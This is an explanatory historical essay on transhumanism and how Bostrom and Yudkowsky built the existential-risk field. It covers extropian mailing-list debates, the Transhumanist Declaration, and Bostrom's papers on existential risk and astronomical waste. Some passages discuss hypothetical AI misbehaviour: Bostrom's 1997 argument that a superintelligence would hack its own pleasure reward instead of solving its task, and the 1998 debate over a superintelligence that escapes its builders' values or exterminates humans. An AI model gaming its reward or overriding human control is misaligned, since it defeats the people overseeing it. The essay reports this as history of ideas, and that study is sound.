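# Transhumanism and the existential-risk movement of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky

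## What is transhumanism, and how did Bostrom and Yudkowsky come to it?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. It became an organised movement in California in the late 1980s. Around 2000 a second movement grew out of it, which works to reduce the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did most to start it, were both active transhumanists at the time. Some early transhumanists now disagree sharply over AI. When Yudkowsky debated the subject with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all active in the movement's early years, he treated advanced AI as a major existential risk, while other participants, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, stressed the risk of not building it.

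In version 2.1 of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) defined transhumanism as a movement whose members hold that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially with technologies that end ageing and enhance human intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. He also defined it as the study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. Humanists already wanted to improve people through education and culture. Transhumanists add direct changes to the body and brain, but hold that anyone should be free to stay unenhanced. Transhumanism differs from ordinary optimism about progress, Bostrom wrote in *What is Transhumanism?* (1998), because it drops an assumption common to older futurology and nearly all political thought, that the human condition is at root a constant.

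A posthuman is a being whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. According to Bostrom, it could be an AI built from scratch, an upload (a human mind transferred to a computer from a detailed brain scan), or a biological human after many cumulative augmentations. The term does not imply that ordinary humans no longer exist.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, and the singularity is a predicted break in history caused by the creation of intelligence greater than human. The usual argument for the singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build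 a better machine, which could build a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Bostrom reported in 2005 that transhumanists disagreed about the singularity. Some thought it likely, while others expected that AI would never bring any very sudden change.

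Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which popularized the term, defines an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is therefore only one form of existential risk.

Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who was writing a doctorate at the London School of Economics in the late 1990s. He directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 to 2024. According to *Nick Bostrom—CV*, he then founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is principal researcher.

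Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, wanted in the same years to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out how to do this, became largely obsolete when he and others created the Singularity Institute in July 2000.

### Before the extropians: Drexler and the Foresight Institute

Separate enthusiasts first pursued many of the ideas that transhumanists later combined. In 1962 Robert Ettinger argued for cryonics, the freezing of the dead until medicine can repair them. A futurist who renamed himself FM-2030 gathered a circle of optimists in New York. Others organised around life extension or space colonies. Bostrom writes that the groups of the 1970s and 1980s were often isolated from one another and had no unified worldview.

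Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was the first book about molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical manufacture of objects to atomic specification. The book centres on the assembler, a submicroscopic, computer-controlled robot arm that would build objects one molecule at a time, much as ribosomes build proteins in living cells. An assembler could make almost any chemically stable structure, including another assembler, so the first one would soon lead to a great many. Bostrom lists possible consequences: an end to most disease and ageing, affordable space colonisation, the revival of cryonics patients, and the rapid creation of vast arsenals.

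Drexler took both halves of that list seriously. The year the book came out, he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology and help introduce it safely. Drexler saw the dangers as a reason to promote the technology early. Tim Freeman, a correspondent of Yudkowsky's, paraphrased Drexler's argument in an exchange that Yudkowsky (1996), in *Interim purpose*, forwarded to the extropians: the sooner nanotechnology happens, the slower it will happen. If work starts while the supporting technology is still primitive, development is slow, and people have longer to plan between the first signs and the consequences. The argument assumes that the supporting technology limits how fast development can go. Yudkowsky replied that the whole thing might take fourteen hours once the right person walked into a nanotechnology laboratory, in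 which case an early start would give people very little extra time.

Whether assemblers are possible remained in dispute. The chemist Richard Smalley maintained that they are not. Research called nanotechnology attracted billions of dollars, though most of it had little to do with Drexler's vision. But the institute gave people who wanted radical technology a place to discuss its dangers. In October 1997, Bostrom wrote that *Engines of Creation* was "so damn brilliant" that he could not leave it off a reading list for academics. His paper on existential risks began as a presentation at a Foresight gathering, and in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* he asked whether it might become a white paper for the institute.

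### More, Morrow and the extropians

Max More, who had moved to California from Britain, and his friend T. O. Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988. They printed fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, and the issue covered life extension, machine intelligence, space, uploading and alternative social systems. "Extropy" was meant as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More, formerly Max O'Connor, chose his new surname as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static". Other extropians also changed their names. *The Subculture* mentions an MP-Infinity and a Skye D'Aureous, and also describes costumes for space colonists and a handshake that ended with both arms thrown toward the sky.

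Sources differ on when More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom gives 1992, while *The Subculture* gives 1990 and adds FM-2030 as a third founding member. The earlier date fits the other dates slightly better, because More published the first version of his principles in 1990, according to Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, and the mailing list followed in 1991. But the people around the magazine could have had principles and a mailing list before they had a formal organisation, so the founding date remains uncertain.

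More's principles turned a taste for the future into a philosophy, extropianism. There were five:

- Boundless expansion: no natural limit on intelligence, lifespan or reach deserves respect merely because it is natural.
- Self-transformation: people should keep improving themselves, in body as well as in mind and character.
- Dynamic optimism: confidence about the future is a reason to act, and waiting for the future to arrive is not enough.
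- Intelligent technology: science and engineering are the means of getting past inherited limits.
- Spontaneous order: good social arrangements grow out of voluntary exchange, as in a market, and need no central planner.

The last of these gave the movement its libertarian colour. None of the five takes disaster as its subject.

The institute held conferences from 1994, but its mailing list mattered more. Many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The more thoughtful regulars, as Bostrom remembers them, included Anders Sandberg (then a neuroscience student in Sweden), Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson. Commenting years later on a Roots of Progress newsletter, More counted Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants and traced most of current transhumanism to the extropians. In September 1998 Vinge joined a discussion of the singularity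 on the list, and a selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) survives. Bostrom says the quality of postings varied, "putting it mildly", and his own included a 1996 email about race and intelligence for which he apologised in 2023.

Most of the list's early postings are lost because nobody archived them. Yudkowsky was horrified to learn this in June 1999. The list was once open only to paying members. The surviving public archive goes back to 1996, and both men first appear in it around then.

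They came with different interests. Yudkowsky had found the singularity in Vinge's postscript to one of his own short stories, according to a message quoted by a list member signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), and he cared about that idea far more than about extropianism. He wanted a pamphlet for newcomers. In a passage quoted by Finney (1996), he argued that the singularity would spread faster than extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to grasp. He wanted the pamphlet to avoid the word "Extropian" unless necessary, since they were selling an idea, "not the cult phenomenon". He was also impatient. When list members talked about inviting someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, and nobody did, he wrote to the man himself (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology*).

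Bostrom came to transhumanism as a philosopher. In January 1997 he sent the list an essay, *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), about a machine with complete knowledge of and power over its own workings. He argued that if its makers tried to motivate it with pleasure, as a reward for solving a physics problem, the machine would see that it could switch the pleasure on directly, at full strength and for as long as it liked, and would lose interest in the physics. Such a machine would therefore need a goal outside itself, such as the problem actually being solved, which it could not achieve by giving itself a false belief that it had solved it. Bostrom also warned more generally against assuming that the laws of human psychology will apply to superintelligences.

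### What the list argued about AI and catastrophe

In November 1996, Freeman objected to a claim on Yudkowsky's website that the goal for now should be to reach the singularity as soon as possible. Freeman thought the goal should be to make reaching it as probable as possible, because the suffering a delay allows is small compared with what is lost if the singularity never comes. Yudkowsky denied that the two goals could conflict. He thought that humanity had little time and that if the singularity had not come by 2035 it never would, so the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed. Nor was he worried that the beings who existed after the singularity, whom the list called Powers, might have no use for people. He claimed to be surer that they would behave morally than that the sun would rise the next day.

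Both men in this exchange saw a future without a singularity as the great catastrophe. Freeman worried that people revived from cryonic suspension might be fit only to be pets, but neither man treated a hostile superintelligence as the main danger.

Bostrom took that possibility seriously, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it on the list in December 1998. In a post of 4 December, Bostrom first disputed a premise in Yudkowsky's case about objective morality. He then distinguished recognising good and bad from acting on that knowledge, which Yudkowsky had treated as one. Bostrom granted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognise good and bad, but he argued that it might not act accordingly, since some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He concluded that the builders of a superintelligence should give it strong moral drives and tie them to a morality that places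 great value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". The builders might get the values wrong, he objected, or two of the values might conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", then imagined a definition so rigid that the machine keeps people alive for aeons, forbids them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and leaves them screaming. He argued that small errors in the first formulation would either cancel out or grow, and nobody could know which. A machine that looked for the correct moral answers, whatever they were, would at least have something to converge on. He gave a 1 per cent chance that imposed values could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination, then divided it by a hundred because people would have to accept the same constraints. In any case, he thought, nobody could stop or steer the singularity, which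 he compared to a three-billion-ton truck.

Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that they should climb aboard early, before the truck picked up speed, and get into the driver's seat. He wanted safeguards against over-rigid values, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision. If the builders still got the values wrong, he wrote, "possibly we're fucked". Yudkowsky had also called it immoral to ensure that superintelligences are kind to humans. Bostrom thought people should do it anyway, because they want to survive. He also argued that it was a form of insurance, since the universe has enough resources to spare some for humans, and if human life does turn out to have great moral value, a machine that destroyed it would have done something hundreds of times worse than Hitler did. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas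 holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

Each saw a difficulty that the other underrated. Yudkowsky saw how hard it is to write down human values without a disastrous mistake. Bostrom's democratic clause was at most a sketch of a remedy, since the machine would still have to interpret "humans" and "decision" as its builders intended. But Yudkowsky's alternative works only if there are moral truths for a machine to find and if finding them moves it to act. Bostrom had challenged the second assumption, and Yudkowsky's answer was little more than a hope. He expected a machine that reasoned cleanly to act on the moral truths it found, and conceded that if it did not, he had no idea where it would end up.

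The following year the quarrel turned to timing. Yudkowsky now gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015, a self-improving AI by 2020, and uploading only in 2040. If that order was right, no human could become superintelligent before the weapons arrived, and only AI might come soon enough to help. So he was not "picky" about which kind of singularity he would accept.

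Den Otter (1999), a list member who wrote under that name, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that nanotechnological weapons were dumb tools in the hands of fairly dumb people, and that one could flee from them, to Mars if need be, but could not escape a superhuman intelligence. He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. He expected every libertarian on the list to agree, because anyone would be wholly at the mercy of a Power other than himself. By July, in a further post, he was calling the plan to build an AI first and hope for its goodwill "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Yudkowsky noted that he himself had used almost the same words about attempts to stop the singularity.

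Den Otter's plan was for a small group to pool its money and upload together. Another member, Michael Lorrey, suggested screening the first uploads for good character with lie detectors and an oath of office. Den Otter thought the most dangerous candidates would pass, and that even a benevolent person's ethics might change beyond recognition after the transition. Yudkowsky rejected den Otter's plan for a different reason. "We're all in this together," he replied in March 1999, saying there was effectively zero chance that some humans would come through the singularity as themselves while others died in it.

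The forecasts of a nanotechnological war before 2015 and of an AI transforming itself into a Power in 2020 did not come true, but some of the arguments do not depend on those dates. By 1999, members of a single mailing list who all wanted posthumans to exist had variously argued for racing to build superintelligence, for slowing its development, and for building human survival into its values.

### The World Transhumanist Association

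While these arguments went on, Bostrom was building a second organisation, partly because of the extropians' politics. Asked in October 1997 how extropianism differed from transhumanism, Bostrom (1997) answered that extropianism included the doctrine that something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing. Extropians were a subset of transhumanists. By then, Aleph in Sweden and another group in the Netherlands had formed or were forming. In the same message, Bostrom mentioned that he would meet David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker, that Sunday to plan an association for Britain.

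On 2 February 1998, Bostrom sent the list his *Announcement* (1998) of an expanded plan for a World Transhumanist Association, with free membership and a *Journal of Transhumanism*. The association aimed to establish transhumanism as a mainstream academic discipline and to make the public aware of "the benefits, but also the risks" of the relevant technologies. In 2005, Bostrom said it was meant to provide a common organisation for transhumanists of every political persuasion and to develop a more mature form of transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings.

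In 1997, before the association was founded, Bostrom had set up a website, *Foundations of Transhumanism*, partly because people kept telling him how hard it was to find transhumanist texts suitable for scholarly use. By October 1998, according to *WTA Update 2*, the journal had published a paper by Hanson on whether a singularity could bring explosive economic growth, and Finney had joined its editorial board. Bostrom and Thom Quinn were also collecting texts for an anthology that they hoped to publish with a university press.

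The mission statement mentioned risk, but risk was not yet central to transhumanism. That August, members of the list were discussing the Doomsday Argument, a probabilistic argument that humanity may well end sooner than people expect, and den Otter asked what the association could do about such things. Bostrom (1998) answered that it could mostly educate people, including transhumanists themselves. The threats he had in mind ranged from meteor impacts and physics experiments to nuclear and germ warfare. He wanted risks, and strategies for reducing them, to gain "a much more prominent place within transhumanism".

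### What the Declaration and the FAQ said about danger

The association's two founding documents were a short Transhumanist Declaration and a much longer FAQ. In March 1998 Bostrom posted a draft of the Declaration to the list as *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), with comments from More, Sandberg, Pearce and den Otter, among others. Its fifth clause stated that it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions kept the benefits of technology from arriving, and also tragic if a disaster or war involving advanced technologies caused intelligent life to go extinct.

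The 2002 version, which Bostrom reprinted in his history, keeps that clause almost word for word. Humanity+ (the association's later name) now publishes a thoroughly rewritten text, which its board adopted in March 2009. It credits the original, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), to 22 people.

| Version | On danger | On bans and technophobia | On politics |
|---|---|---|---|
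| Draft, March 1998 | Extinction through advanced technology "would also be tragic" | Openness serves better than bans; "ill-motivated technophobia" could cost the benefits | "Politically neutral", though most transhumanists believe in individual freedom |
| 2002 | The same sentence | The same, without "ill-motivated" | No support for any party, politician or platform |
| March 2009 | A separate clause on serious risks; reducing existential risks is an urgent priority | No such clause | Individual rights, solidarity with all people, duties to future generations |

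The first two versions present extinction as the second half of a balanced pair. They call it a tragedy but don't call for spending money or effort to prevent it. The 2009 version, written eleven years after the first, says that preventing it should be "heavily funded". It gives the same priority to preserving life and health, relieving grave suffering, and improving human foresight and wisdom, so the revisers did not put survival above everything else. They also removed the sentence that preferred openness to prohibition and added that "not all change is progress". The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* presents the revised text as one of that group's two official position documents.

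The FAQ was meant to address objections. Bostrom announced the first full version in February 1999 in *The FAQ is completed!*, where he wrote that some objections rest on misunderstandings and deserve a vigorous reply, but that others point to genuine problems, which he did not want to smooth over with clever rhetoric. More than fifty people had commented on drafts. Yudkowsky's name is missing from the Declaration, but the FAQ's acknowledgements, as reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation, list him among the contributors.

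In April 1998 Bostrom tried out two one-sentence explanations of transhumanism for use in conversation, in *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998). Both were about using technology or rational methods to overcome biological limits, and neither mentioned harm. By 2003 the study of "potential dangers" was half of the formal definition. Bostrom warned in the same answer that even the survival of the species could be at risk, and he called efforts to prevent disasters an essential part of the transhumanist agenda. Separate questions in the document covered whether the new technologies could cause human extinction, whether governments should ban them, and whether posthumans or superintelligent machines would threaten people who had stayed as they were.

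### Libertarians and democratic transhumanists

The Declaration's neutrality allowed people of opposed politics to belong to one association, but it left open what they should want from governments. The early extropians combined a liberal outlook on culture with laissez-faire economics. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), James Hughes combined the same cultural liberalism with social democracy, which he called democratic transhumanism. In Bostrom's account of the book, Hughes argued that the best posthuman future requires that technologies be safe, that everyone have access to them, and that individuals keep control over their own bodies. He and the extropians disagreed over the first two. Hughes wanted the state to regulate new technologies for safety and ensure that the benefits reached more than a wealthy or technically adept elite, while the extropians trusted markets and voluntary arrangements.

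More also narrowed the gap by gradually distancing himself from the libertarian element. He replaced "spontaneous order" among his principles with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control and favours decentralised power without committing anyone to anarcho-capitalism. By then Bostrom had begun to work with Hughes, and in 2004 the two founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank for the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities. According to the encyclopedia article *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom is no longer involved in the institute or the World Transhumanist Association.

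Hughes saw transhumanism as one end of a new political dimension, with bioconservatism at the other. Bioconservatives oppose using technology to expand human capacities or alter human nature. The best known were Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, and Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism "the world's most dangerous idea". Most of their fears were about genes, drugs and human dignity. Some bioethicists wanted to make inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity because they thought enhanced and unenhanced people would end up enslaving or killing one another.

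Bostrom rejected that forecast for gene therapies that improve health, memory or lifespan. But he accepted that if people ever became able to create a single entity that could destroy the human race, such as a superintelligent machine, doing so without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features could count as a crime against humanity. He named Drexler, Yudkowsky and himself as transhumanists for whom reducing existential risks had become a central preoccupation.

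## How did Bostrom turn a transhumanist hope into a case for reducing existential risk?

In 1998 Bostrom wanted transhumanists to pay more attention to risk. By 2003 he was telling them to make reducing it their top priority and giving non-transhumanists a reason to do the same. He pointed out to transhumanists that nobody will become posthuman if humanity dies out first. His argument to utilitarians was that the future could hold so many happy lives that a slightly better chance of reaching it outweighs almost any other good. People can accept the utilitarian argument without wanting to be posthuman, but Bostrom's largest estimates of the number of future lives depend on space colonies and simulated minds, which transhumanists had been discussing for years.

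### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in March 2002, while he was in the philosophy department at Yale. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which his World Transhumanist Association had launched as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

Bostrom defined existential risk by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global, and it can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. A terminal outcome can leave its victims alive. Bostrom counted a life sentence as terminal for the prisoner because it radically reduces his potential to live the sort of life he aspires to. Humanity could likewise survive but lose nearly all of its potential.

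What humanity might become is a further question, and Bostrom answered it as a transhumanist. He divided existential risks into four classes and borrowed some of the names from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

- **Bang:** Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design. For example, someone releases self-replicating nanotechnological robots that eat the biosphere.
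- **Crunch:** human life continues, but humanity permanently loses its potential to develop into posthumanity. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world, make its rule stable with surveillance or mind control, and stop technological progress.
- **Shriek:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. One uploaded mind might make itself smarter and smarter until nobody could resist it, then prevent everyone else from uploading.
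- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Uploads and AIs can copy themselves almost instantly, so those that spend nothing on play or other unproductive pursuits might outbreed the rest until such pursuits disappear.

Only the definition of a bang doesn't mention posthumans. The other three depend on whether posthumanity arrives, what form it takes and what becomes of it. So a peaceful and healthy human world that lasted until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable would count as an existential disaster if nobody in it could ever become posthuman. Bostrom accepted this, and his list of crunches includes "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult. He concluded that people should not blame technology for existential risk, because without it humanity would have no chance of avoiding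 an existential disaster. His reason holds, but only because he had defined existential disaster to include a failure to develop. Someone who thinks a permanently human future could be good has no reason to accept his conclusion. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp later made a broader complaint of this kind about the whole field.

The definition had less effect on Bostrom's priorities than one might expect. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs and did not want them to dominate anyone's thinking. In his rough ranking of bangs, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus. Almost anyone would call these disasters, whatever they thought of posthumans. But he gave shrieks a substantial probability, and judging what counts as a shriek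 requires some view of which posthuman futures are desirable.

Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He called this a subjective opinion, gave no calculation, and added that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve serious attention.

### Maxipok

People usually manage risks by trial and error, limiting the damage when something goes wrong and then improving the safeguards. Nobody can do this after an existential disaster. Safety from such disasters is also a global public good, so each country that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit, and most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

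Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any future without an existential disaster. He did not present it as an absolute principle, because there are other moral aims. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Every action's worst case includes extinction, since a collapse of the physical vacuum could in theory reach the Earth at any moment. Following maximin would therefore mean choosing whatever is best on the assumption that the end is near, which Bostrom said implies partying as if there were no tomorrow.

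Maxipok divides all possible futures into two groups and ignores differences within each. Under the 2002 definition, permanently giving up advanced technology would be a crunch, so maxipok also rules that out as a way to make humanity safe. Bostrom instead recommended "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Under this approach, vaccines would come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnological robots would come before the robots.

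In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence developed early, for reasons of safety. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could shorten the period in which destructive nanotechnology existed without a defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The argument depends on nanotechnology arriving soon after superintelligence. If it does not, developing superintelligence early brings its dangers forward and does less to reduce others.

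Bostrom also argued that preventing a disaster could justify military force. He imagined a country that insisted on developing molecular assemblers without adequate regulation, at a time when dangerous replicators were much easier to build than defences. If persuasion failed, he wrote, other states would have a responsibility to use force, even if that country had attacked no one.

Many people now alive want very much not to die and would like the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then a smooth transition eighty years away is itself a major existential risk, because almost everyone now living will be dead by then. On that view, the 150,000 deaths that occur every day are already part of a disaster in progress. Bostrom said that whether a desirable future has to include these people is a profound problem about value, which he would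 not try to resolve.

### What would be lost

The following year Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, explained why failing to become posthuman would be a loss. Chimpanzees lack the intelligence to understand human philosophy, friendship or ambition, he wrote, and humans may be in the same position towards posthumans. The ways of living, thinking and feeling that human brains allow are presumably a tiny part of what the laws of physics permit, and some of the rest may be extremely valuable. According to Bostrom, the core value of transhumanism is having the opportunity to explore these other possibilities.

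One objection is that people have no reason to care about values they cannot grasp. Bostrom answered it with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, provided you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. By that test, some posthuman ways of being may already be among your values, just as someone who has never heard music may have a reason to want hearing. But the theory shows only that such values are possible. Bostrom said that nobody can yet judge whether people who fully understood posthuman life would want it, and he treated this as a reason to explore carefully and in small steps.

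Bostrom named three conditions for the transhumanist project: global security, technological progress and wide access. He called security the most fundamental and said it was not negotiable. If humanity goes extinct or permanently destroys its potential to develop, nobody will explore the posthuman realm. In this argument, concern about existential risk follows directly from transhumanism, because reducing that risk is a means to its central aim.

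Wide access, by contrast, gave Bostrom a reason to move as fast as possible, other things being equal. He wanted everyone, including people alive today, to have the opportunity to become posthuman, and he again cited the 150,000 who die each day without it. To show why it matters who benefits, he imagined that someone painlessly killed all six billion people then alive and replaced them with six billion very similar new ones. He thought this plainly wrong, because human beings are not disposable. Yet the two populations would be about equally good under a theory that simply adds up well-being, and Bostrom based the argument of his other 2003 paper on a theory of that kind.

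*Letter from Utopia* has the same two sides. Bostrom published an early version on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on 31 December 2005. In the later version (Bostrom, 2008), a posthuman writes to a present-day reader whom he hopes he once was. The posthuman has read all our libraries in an instant. He compares the best moment of a human life to the word "sun" written in yellow ink, and his own life to the actual sun. He asks for three transformations: secure life by defeating ageing and disease, expand cognition beyond that of any human genius, and raise well-being by rebuilding the parts of the brain that produce suffering.

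He also writes on behalf of others who depend on the reader to become real, including possible futures of children not yet born and artificial persons whom nobody has yet made. The letter therefore describes two losses. Living people would miss a much better life, and a great many others would never live. Someone who doubts that we can wrong a person who never exists can still take the first loss seriously.

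The posthuman gives mixed advice on how quickly to create Utopia. He defines guilt in Utopia as "our knowledge that we could have created Utopia sooner". But he also warns that many moths have burned in pursuit of a brighter future, and advises the reader to go easy on engineering paradise until people have the wisdom to do it right. The letter conveys what is at stake but doesn't explain how to weigh delay against risk.

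### How much delay is safety worth?

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom adopted total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, so additional happy lives add value. He then estimated how many lives the universe could support.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 biological humans at a time. If a lifetime lasts roughly a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of 10^23 potential lives.

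The figure is much higher if minds can run on computers. A computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and Bostrom assumed that a human brain performs about 10^17. One star could then support 10^25 simulated people, and 10^13 stars could support 10^38. A century lasts a little over three billion seconds, so each second of delay means some thirty trillion fewer biological lives, or about 3 × 10^28 fewer simulated ones.

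Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should want technology developed as safely as possible rather than as fast as possible, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. Suppose that a civilisation, once established among the stars, would flourish for a billion years. A year's delay would lose one billionth of the total, while raising the chance of success by one percentage point would gain one hundredth of it, enough to make up for a delay of ten million years. If success is far from certain, the same gain would make up for a longer delay. At even odds the figure is almost twenty million years, because there is only an even chance that anyone would have enjoyed the lost years.

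The 10^23 or 10^38 lives show how much is at stake in total, but population size doesn't affect how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. That depends only on how long the future lasts and how likely people are to reach it. Tim Freeman had made the same argument to Yudkowsky in 1996, without the figures.

An exchange rate between delay and safety doesn't show whether a particular delay would make people any safer. If stopping work for a decade leaves the risk unchanged, the decade is pure waste in Bostrom's sense, and if superintelligence really would protect people from nanotechnological weapons, stopping could make things worse. The calculation also depends on counting lives that might never begin. A person-affecting view judges an outcome only by its effects on particular people, usually those who already exist, and on that view the loss from delay looks very different.

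Later writers mostly focused on the lesson about safety rather than the delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, the phrase now usually refers to the loss from a failed or flawed expansion into space. Carl Shulman, for example, applied it to human extinction caused by an asteroid.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

A decade after the first paper, Bostrom restated the concept in a draft, *The concept of existential risk* (2011). He published the final version, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in *Global Policy*, a journal with no connection to transhumanism. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* kept both halves of his definition, extinction and a lasting loss of potential, but specified that the potential was for "desirable future development". In the definitions of the four classes of risk, Bostrom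 replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity", which means having nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is feasible.

| 2002 class | What happens | 2013 class | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out suddenly | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Humanity survives but can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
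| Shriek | Posthumanity takes an extremely narrow form | Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what we value | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them |

Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 classes do not match exactly. In 2002 he listed the slow loss of human values through competition under whimpers, but in 2013 he put most such cases under flawed realization, reasoning that the civilisation was doomed from the moment it matured.

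Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk kept much of the substance of his 2002 one. By "humanity" he meant Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species, and he wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biological nature may itself be an existential catastrophe. A technologically mature civilisation could re-engineer human biology, emulate whole brains, build superintelligent minds and settle space. Permanent stagnation includes "plateauing", in which progress levels off permanently somewhat above the present level. A peaceful human world that never becomes posthuman is therefore a disaster under both definitions. In 2013 all four classes of existential risk, including extinction, were defined in terms of technological maturity, whereas posthumanity had figured in three of the 2002 classes.

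But Bostrom made one real change by replacing posthumanity with technological maturity. Posthumanity is a kind of being, whereas technological maturity is a set of capabilities, which a civilisation can have without using. Bostrom says in a note that it is enough for the technologies to be available, so people who could enhance themselves and chose not to would have reached technological maturity. Whether their future was flawed would then depend on a judgement about what is valuable, which the definition does not settle. A transhumanist and someone who wants to stay human can therefore use the same definition and disagree about which futures are flawed. They cannot both accept it if the latter also wants to rule out the technologies for ever.

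Bostrom's main calculation still assumed that lives have positive value and that this value can be added up, whenever the lives occur. But he also argued that people with other ethical views have reasons to reduce existential risk. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Bostrom added that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, break the chain by which each generation passes on what it inherited, and presumably displease a God who had created the human species. None of these reasons requires a desire for posthumans, although most apply more clearly to extinction than to a future in which humanity lives comfortably but stops advancing.

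Bostrom also argued that because people may not yet know what would make the future go well, they should keep their options open and try to leave the choice to a later humanity with greater intelligence, sounder judgement, better coordination and more powerful technology. He compared humanity's present situation to a rocket in mid-flight. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or in space for a long time, but it will crash if it throttles back in mid-flight to save fuel. The comparison assumes that humanity has already left the ground and cannot land again, which a critic of rapid technological change would dispute.

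The new paper also gave a smaller estimate that did not depend on space travel or simulated minds. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, there could be 10^16 human lives to come. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. With simulated minds, the estimate rises to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Bostrom wrote that even if this larger estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. (That is 10^20, but multiplying his figures gives 10^30.) In a note he conceded that theories which add up value in this way have unresolved problems with very small probabilities.

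### Thorstad's objection

All these sums assume that people who survive the present danger will enjoy a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad challenged this assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Many people who care about existential risk also think the risk is high. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions one estimate of one in six for this century. Thorstad argued that, under a wide range of assumptions, a higher risk makes it less important, rather than more, to reduce the risk.

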